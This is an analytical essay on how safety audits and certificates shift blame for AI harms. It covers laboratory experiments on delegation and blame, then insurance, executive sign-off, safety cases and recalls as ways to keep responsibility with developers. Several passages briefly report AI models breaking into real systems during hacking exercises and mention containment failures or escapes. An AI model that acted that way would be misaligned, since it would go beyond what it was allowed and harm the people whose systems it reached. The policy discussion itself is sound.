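Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, doubts that audits always provide the knowledge that an honest maker would rely on. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, starting in the early 1980s, and traces this to political demands for accountability. According to a summary by the French college Cnam's seminar *Philosophie et Management*, one of his central points is that the new audits mostly check an organisation's systems of control. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for recording surgical errors without learning whether its surgeons are any good.

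Power calls such audits "rituals of verification" in his subtitle. They can reassure the public simply because they took place, whatever the auditor learned. Organisations also adapt by producing paperwork that auditors can check, which may have little to do with doing the work well.

TÜV's visits to PIP fit this description closely, and the audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could fit it too. A developer that passed could truthfully claim to have followed its own framework, but not to have relied on the auditor's judgement that the model was safe, because the auditor wouldn't have made one.

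The accounting scholar Josephine Maltby challenged Power's account in *There is no such thing as audit society*, while acknowledging its enormous influence. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics who wanted a better explanation of how the effects of auditing persist. His thesis is a broad interpretation of a whole period, so it can't establish that any particular audit is empty. The Gujarat experiment is a counterexample, because factories there polluted less once their auditors had good reason to report honestly.

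### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also move to whoever was using the product when it failed. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who gets the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the system's reputation.

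A passed test makes the operator more likely to be blamed, because investigators may assume that a certified machine worked properly and look for what the operator did wrong. The RISE Act would have written this division of blame into law by leaving doctors liable for malpractice while protecting the developer whose model misled them.

Blaming the operator is sometimes fair, as when a doctor ignores an obvious warning. But suppose a hospital gives a doctor 200 AI recommendations to approve each day, with a minute for each, and one of them is dangerous (the figures are invented). If she misses the dangerous one, most of the fault lies with the people who designed her job, even though she approved it.

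*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) reverses Elish's idea. When an AI model does something harmful, people say it "went rogue". The machine then becomes the crumple zone and absorbs the blame, while the people behind it escape attention.

### "The Conscience Fallacy"

Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the essay in November 2026. It starts from the claim that a model's judgement comes from people, who wrote the text it learned from, ranked its answers during training, drafted its guiding principles, and set the thresholds that determine which safeguards it needs. A model that breaks a limit is therefore breaking one that people set, in a situation they didn't foresee. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but thinks this is a failure of human judgement and shouldn't be counted as the machine's own act.

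Singhal then distinguishes safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner writes. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society is safe from guns only if people don't shoot each other, which also depends on laws, training and norms.

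Singhal argues that, by these definitions, AI developers' safety frameworks mostly provide security. The developer picks the risks to track, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. It could follow its framework perfectly, and the system made up of the model, its users and its connected tools could still be unsafe. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because somebody has installed a conscience in the model.

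Singhal considers the objection that it is reasonable to start with a model's abilities, since developers' frameworks already assess how people will use the model and what harm might remain after safeguards, and make particular parts of the company responsible. Singhal agrees that this is a reasonable start, and notes that OpenAI now describes safeguards at every stage from training to release and that independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice. But Singhal objects that the process ends with the developer deciding which risks the public should tolerate, when the developer's own conduct is in question. Singhal is arguing about what these measures should be called, and leaves open how well they work.

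The argument is convincing about thresholds, because a developer that passes its own test can't claim to have relied on anyone else's judgement. It is less accurate about the choice of risks, since California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by statute. Developers also don't always blame the machine alone, since Anthropic also blamed its own security and training decisions for the break-ins.

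Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. Thompson similarly criticized the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding individual blame. The inquiry's report found that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so reformers couldn't tell which jobs to change.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

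Whatever ethicists conclude, the public may excuse a maker because someone else was involved. Economists have studied this with games in which people divide real money and can pay to punish each other.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could split 20 points, worth about $2.40 each, either equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. In some versions, the first player could also hand the choice to the second, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the remaining players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

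When first players chose the unfair split themselves, they lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. The two players' combined punishment was about the same in both cases, so most of the blame had moved from the first player to the second.

The first players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they could not. Those who delegated ended up with 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegating still deflected punishment after people had seen it several times, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

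In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. This provided less protection. First players lost 2.98 points when the die picked the unfair split and 4.64 when they picked it themselves.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, used an intermediary with less freedom. The first player had $10 to divide with a receiver, but could sell the right to divide it to an intermediary, who couldn't refuse. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. If the first player sold the right for the full $10, the receiver got nothing unless the intermediary took a loss. The result was essentially the same as when the first player kept everything, but the average punishment fell from $5.22 to $4.30. Punishment was lower even among people who expected the sale to make the outcome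 less fair.

| How the first player got the money | Punishment for acting directly | Punishment when somebody or something else was involved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher: let another player choose | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 69% |
| The same, over ten rounds | 3.43 points | 0.86 points | 75% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher: let a die choose | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 36% |
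| Coffman: sold the right to divide $10, for $10 | $5.22 | $4.30 | 18% |
| Coffman: made an intermediary take $10 from the receiver and pass it on | $7.67 | $6.38 | 17% |

The last of these results comes from a single session with 24 people. In another of Coffman's games, which involved allowing an intermediary to take money, the intermediary made no significant difference.

*Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* found that people who acted selfishly through an intermediary were punished less, even when delegating had made a fair outcome impossible. The intermediary was punished more, despite having no fair option. In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors*, Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2017) found that sellers punished a buyer less for a low price if it came from an auction than if the buyer had dictated it. An auction is an impersonal procedure, as a safety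 test is supposed to be.

Delegating can also make people behave worse. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people either share money with a recipient themselves or hire agents to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as responsibility being spread, so that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

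Using a go-between doesn't always shield a decision maker from blame. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let decision makers announce unfair choices through a spokesperson, and recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson.

### Disclosure as licence

A certifier could try to address its conflict of interest by disclosing that the maker pays its fee. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether such disclosure helps. Students estimated the value of jars of coins after seeing them for about ten seconds from three feet away. Before each estimate, an adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and only half of the students paired with these advisers knew about that incentive.

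| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators trusted these advisers a little less, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their errors grew by about 30%. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may inflate their figures because they expect people to discount them, and may feel that misleading somebody is fair once that person has been warned.

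The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average estimate after disclosure happened to be almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the coins, and the exaggerated advice pushed their estimates up. But an accurate average doesn't help a student whose estimate is far too high for one jar and far too low for the next.

In a later experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with a reputation to protect gave little biased advice until the experimenters introduced disclosure. Their advice then became self-serving. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory studies disagree, and that some suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms can prevent these effects. They think the studies that favour disclosure make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. An auditor's biased judgement of an AI model's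 risk would be much harder to detect, and the auditor may not realise that the fee has influenced it.

So a maker doesn't meet the second condition of honest reliance by printing "the manufacturer paid for this test" on a certificate. Buyers learn from the notice that the tester may be biased, but it doesn't make the tester any less biased.

### How far laboratory games apply to certified products

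None of these games involved a product, a safety test or a certificate. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main game, the second player made the unfair choice and profited from it. A testing laboratory doesn't decide to sell the heater, so it would probably take less of the blame. Coffman's intermediary is a closer match because the first player set a price that largely determined the result. The reduction in that game was only 18%.

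Bartling and Fischbacher also limited each punisher to seven points, so nobody could punish both players severely. This limit may have exaggerated how far blaming one person reduces blame for another. The players were anonymous students with a few dollars at stake, nobody was injured, and no journalists were looking for the person in charge.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the first players in these games knew exactly what an unfair split would do to the others, while a heater maker might not know that its heater is dangerous. When punishers went easier on players who acted through somebody else, they were mostly responding to the indirectness itself. A real maker may also have an honest excuse, so a certificate could reduce blame by more than the games suggest, and some of that reduction would be deserved. If the public learned that the maker had deceived the tester, the certificate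 could easily increase blame instead, as it did for Volkswagen and Boeing.

The games are even less informative about AI developers, because it is unclear whether people see a model as something that makes choices. Singhal's worry that the machine will absorb the blame depends on people seeing it that way. In Zurich, leaving the choice to a die protected people much less than leaving it to another person, so a developer might keep most of the blame if the public sees its model as a machine following its training.

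The experiments give good reason to suspect companies' motives for wanting certificates. People who expected punishment looked for someone to put between themselves and the decision, even when that person added no value. A maker could want a tester for the same reason. An experiment could measure the effect of a certificate more directly by giving people the same account of an accident and varying only whether the product had passed a test, who had paid for the test, and whether the maker had hidden anything from the tester.

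## Rules that keep responsibility with the developer

Legislators have several ways to stop an AI developer from using its tester as a shield. Other industries have used most of them for decades, and each deals with a different failure.

### Saying that a pass does not limit liability

The simplest rule, written into the law that creates a safety test, is that passing the test does not remove liability. The American car safety statute has had such a rule since 1966. Under its current wording in the U.S. Code, complying with a safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," so a carmaker can't end a lawsuit just by proving that its car met the standard.

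That sentence didn't save Alexis Geier's suit over a missing airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co*, the Supreme Court read it as removing only the defence that compliance automatically protects a manufacturer. Federal law still overrode state claims that conflicted with it.

A legislature that wants to allow such lawsuits therefore needs a second sentence that preserves claims for damages even when they conflict with the aims of the federal scheme. It could make an exception for a developer that caused harm by doing exactly what a regulator ordered, as EU law does. The FRONTIER Act contains neither sentence.

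Nobody seems to have measured whether the 1966 clause made carmakers more careful. Its main drawback is uncertainty, since a company can follow every rule and still lose in court. The clause also leaves the injured person to prove her case, and it doesn't help her if the company has no money.

### Compulsory insurance

Nearly every American state makes car owners insure against the harm they do to others. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes the same requirement for frontier AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a fellow, republished the essay.

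Under this scheme, an insurer takes over the job of a private verifier. A verifier that the developer chooses and pays may lose the client if it is strict, and usually loses little if it is lenient. An insurer has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because it has to pay the claims if its estimate is too low and loses the client to a competitor if it is too high. Its capital stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it also has a reason to keep watching the developer and demand fixes. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but wouldn't have to judge which models are safe.

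Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its forerunner in 1894 because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a faulty toaster would usually hurt the people who bought it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI model that might attack strangers' computers.

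In an invented example, a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster but could pay at most $1 billion. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $50 million of harm a year on average but save the uninsured developer only $5 million. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the premium would be about $100 million plus the insurer's costs. An insurer that could verify the safeguard would take about $50 million off, so the developer would buy the safeguard. An insurer that couldn't tell whether it worked would charge the full premium either way. The safeguard would then save the developer nothing, so the developer would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

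Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect something like the second outcome for many AI risks, because it happened with insurance against hacking. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data, and they doubled or tripled many premiums after a wave of ransomware surprised them in 2019 and 2020. Insurers assessed customers' security with questionnaires, partly because customers disliked anything more intrusive, and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry. After an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained it.

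Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any history of losses. Insurers can charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would reward developers for giving outsiders access. Such pricing seems more realistic for a handful of developers with enormous policies than for thousands of businesses with small ones, because the insurer could afford a proper inspection.

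*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) surveys cases in which insurers did and didn't reduce harm, and reaches a similar conclusion. Insurance has the most potential to help with catastrophes that hit outsiders, since customers do little to discipline the company. Trout would require insurance only for those risks and steer developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. A developer couldn't use an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though it didn't fund the research.

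A joint insurer would also gain from safety work that no single developer would pay for. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gets more of the benefit than the owner does. But a joint insurer would have no competitors, and Weil relies on competition to keep premiums accurate.

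Nuclear power is the main precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owner of each large American reactor to carry private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But the Act also shields the industry by capping its liability at the total available and leaving anything further to Congress. Legislators could require similar shared contributions for AI without capping liability.

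Even $16 billion would be far too little for the worst disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, a thousand times as much. Neither the developer nor an insurer could pay for such a loss, so the premium wouldn't reflect the risk. Weil would keep public oversight of these risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. Precautions against smaller harms often reduce these risks too. For example, better containment during tests would prevent both ordinary break-ins and worse escapes.

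Insurers offer far less cover than necessary. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Specialised AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. A sudden requirement for $10 billion could amount to a ban. Investors might supply some of the difference through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. They would put up money in advance, earn regular payments from the developer, and lose their investment if a defined disaster happened.

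Compulsory insurance also can't be combined with a liability shield. Weil and Arnold (2025) told the state's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. If nobody can sue the developer, the insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to care whether the model is safe.

### A signature from a named executive

Shareholders pay a company's fines, while the executive who approved the product may have left with a bonus. Requiring a named person to sign off on the product is supposed to fix this and to stop everyone from claiming that safety was somebody else's job.

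After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to make executives responsible for their companies' accounts through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each financial report and that, as far as they know, it is true and presents the company's finances fairly. Knowingly signing a false report can be a crime. Section 404 requires companies to report weaknesses in their controls against error and fraud, and auditors must check those controls at larger companies.

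*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and found that financial reporting had improved. The review couldn't establish how much of this was due to the Act, because the Act covered almost every large public company at once and left few to compare them with. Evidence on the signatures is especially limited. One study found that share prices responded when executives certified their accounts, and another found no response. In *FSU researcher* (Yeager, 2007), Bruce Haslem, who worked on the second study, said the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". But share prices can't show whether executives read the accounts more carefully before signing, which is the effect that matters for AI.

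The evidence for section 404 is better. Companies just above the $75 million threshold at which it applied reported their earnings more cautiously than companies just below it. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Checking the controls may therefore do more good than requiring a signature.

Prosecutors have struggled to punish false certifications. The first chief executive they charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, over as much as $2.7 billion of fake revenue. CFO, a business magazine, reported that the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion. *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's review of five years of enforcement, found that the Securities and Exchange Commission rarely pursued a false certification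 unless it also found fraud or serious accounting irregularities.

Britain went further after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Since 2016, regulators have had to approve a bank's senior managers. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to carry them out. This resembles Thompson's idea of deciding in advance who will answer for a failure.

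In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many couldn't get into their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on assurances from the supplier, and in 2023 the regulator fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check them. Under a similar rule for AI, an executive couldn't rely on an outside evaluator's report without doing enough to check it.

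The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Those firms were answering their own regulator, and Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* noted that the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, firms reported only 16 breaches of the conduct rules by senior managers in about four and a half years, across roughly 7,850 approved posts. The low number could mean that managers behaved well or that firms didn't report breaches. The journalist Huw Jones reported that lawyers were surprised by how few penalties regulators had imposed.

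The regime has had drawbacks too. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* described people refusing senior posts or playing down their importance. Banks also had to certify less senior staff every year, and several firms told the government that these certificates had become a formality. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the yearly certificates from the statute and halve the regime's burden, while keeping senior managers accountable.

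An AI law should therefore require signatures from a few people with the power to stop a release, not from hundreds of engineers. Otherwise a company could give the job to a head of safety whom the chief executive can overrule, and that person would become another of Elish's moral crumple zones. The law should also specify what the signers certify, such as that the tester received every relevant result and that the version on sale is the one it examined.

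### Making the developer argue that the system is safe

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is meant for cases where a product passes a test that doesn't match how it will be used. A heater maker, for example, would have to explain why a test on a hard floor was enough for a heater in a carpeted bedroom. An AI developer might argue that its model can't do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't do it even without them. Each argument needs different evidence, and the developer would have to state the assumptions behind it.

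Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must now identify the major hazards on each platform, show how they control them, and get the regulator to accept the case before they start work. British waters haven't had another platform disaster on that scale, though the industry changed its equipment and training at the same time.

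A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was "safe anyway".

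For AI, a safety case would be most useful where it replaced a vague reassurance with a claim people could check. A safety case for the hacking exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems would have had to state that the models couldn't reach the internet, which somebody could have tested by trying to open a web page. A claim that a model's character makes it unlikely to misbehave is much harder to check, and a long document could make it look better supported than it is.

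Developers that sign the EU's code of practice already have to explain in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable, which is much of what a safety case requires. Preparing and reviewing a safety case mainly takes expert time, from the developer and from a reviewer who knows enough to disagree. Regulators would need such reviewers, and developers can usually pay them more.

### When the model or the evidence changes

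A passed safety test applies to one version of a product on one date. EU certificates for medical devices last five years at most, and some changes to a device require a new review sooner. A fixed period works better for an implant than for an AI model, which a developer may change several times in a month.

Weil's insurance proposal contains a more suitable rule. An insurer would reassess a developer after a major training run, a decision to let anyone download a model, or the discovery of abilities beyond those already evaluated. Smaller updates would stay under the existing policy. A law on testing could make a pass lapse after the same events, and also after the removal of a safeguard or a credible report of a failure that the test should have caught. The developer couldn't then rely on the old result in court until somebody repeated the test, though it wouldn't necessarily have to withdraw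 the model.

If every change cancelled a pass, developers might put off safety fixes to avoid retesting. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI. A company can ask the agency to approve a plan listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and then only changes outside the plan need a new review. For AI models, developers could release urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards by a set deadline.

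A pass that can lapse is useful only if somebody learns about the failures. American carmakers must tell the road safety agency within five working days of deciding that a car has a safety defect, and then recall it. But staff at GM knew about problems with the ignition switch for about a decade before the 2014 recall. The agency fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting late, and Congress tripled the maximum the following year. The deadline had done little good because GM could put off deciding that the switch was defective. A rule for AI should count the deadline from when staff receive credible evidence of a defect.

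The state laws on frontier models already require reports of critical safety incidents, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, summarises as the theft of a model or alarming behaviour that suggests a catastrophic risk. More broadly, Bullock argues that a company can comply with California's law without revealing much, and that xAI has published only a cursory framework. Bullock also found that the draft federal bill of June 2026 gave auditors wide powers to judge a developer's safeguards but didn't clearly require the developer to fix any they found inadequate.

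The government has already forced something like a recall. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. According to Bullock, this meant in practice that Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thinks officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. A recall law would set out what evidence the government needs and how the developer can appeal. It could work well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies.

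### Penalties for misusing a pass

Arconic withheld its worst fire tests from a certifier, and Boeing employees deceived the FAA. A company can also tell the tester everything and then exaggerate the result to the public. US regulations forbid the maker of a medical device that reached the market by the FDA's quicker route from suggesting that the agency has officially approved the device. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from advertising a model as "government tested" when officials had checked only whether it could help with cyberattacks.

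California's law on frontier models bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is weak. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the $1 million limit applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about 18 hours.

Fines also have to account for the chance that the developer won't be caught. If misleading a tester is worth $50 million to a developer and the chance of discovery is one in ten (these figures are also invented), cheating pays unless the fine is more than $500 million. Legislators could add consequences that don't depend on setting the right amount, such as Connecticut's ban on showing the jury a result that the developer got by misleading its verifier. A court could also give injured people more time to sue if the company had hidden a failed test. These penalties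 help only after someone discovers the deception, so they also depend on whistleblowers and records.

Strict rules on advertising could lead cautious companies to say less about their tests. A standard notice would reduce that risk by showing them what they could safely say. It would list the version, the danger tested, the date, who did the test, who paid for it, and which safeguards were switched on. A developer that used the notice accurately would face no penalty for mentioning that it passed.

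### Small developers and the incentive to test

Opponents of heavy liability expect it to protect large companies from competition, because those companies can spread the cost of lawyers, insurance and compliance staff over more revenue. Sarbanes-Oxley gives this objection some support. Coates and Srinivasan found that the law's direct costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from having auditors check their internal controls. About half of the small audit firms stopped auditing public companies, although the firms that left had tended to do worse work. However, Coates (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told Congress that the law's costs, adjusted for inflation, began to fall once regulators simplified the audits in 2007.

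The state AI laws exempt small developers from their heavier duties. But a start-up could still release a dangerous model, and being unable to pay large damages would give it an advantage over a richer competitor, to the detriment of anyone it might hurt. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage. Weil thinks the system is working as intended when a developer has to change direction because it can't afford the premium.

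This is a good answer if the premium reflects the danger. If insurers charge newcomers more only because they know less about them, the higher premiums will protect established developers without making anyone safer. A legislature could reduce the problem by basing the required cover on what a model can do and how people will use it, and by giving new developers access to a shared insurance pool.

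The other objection is that full liability discourages testing. Insurance gives developers a further reason to test, since an insurer should charge more if it has no test results. The experience with hacking suggests that this incentive may not be enough, so a law could also require developers to show the insurer all their results.

Regulators would also have to expect more reports of problems at first. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the number of companies correcting their published accounts rose sharply as audits improved, and then fell. If AI developers report more problems after a new law, the law may be working. If regulators punished every report, developers would soon report fewer problems.

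### Which failures each rule leaves open

None of these rules deals with all four failures in the table, and only compulsory insurance does much for victims of a company that can't pay. Most do little about testers that depend on the developer for income. Assigning testers at random and paying them from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would address that problem more directly. Tests that the developer hasn't seen, like the EPA's road tests, would make cheating harder.

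| Rule | The developer games the test | The tester is captured | The product changes after the pass | The company cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass does not limit liability | Partly covered: victims can sue if they can prove their case | Partly covered: a court can reject the tester's verdict | Partly covered: the developer is still liable for the new version | Open |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly covered: the insurer may be fooled, but it pays | Mostly covered, up to the policy limit | Partly covered: major changes lead to a new assessment | Covered up to the policy limit, open above it |
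| Executive signature | Partly covered: it deters executives who know | Open | Open, unless the executive signs again | Open |
| Safety case | Partly covered: the developer must justify its choice of test | Open | Partly covered: the case applies only to a stated version and use | Open |
| Lapsing passes, with duties to monitor, report and recall | Partly covered: failures in use may expose it | Open | Mostly covered, except for downloaded models | Open |
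| Penalties for misusing a pass | Partly covered, if somebody finds out | Open, unless the developer misled the tester | Partly covered: the developer can't advertise an old pass for a new version | Open |
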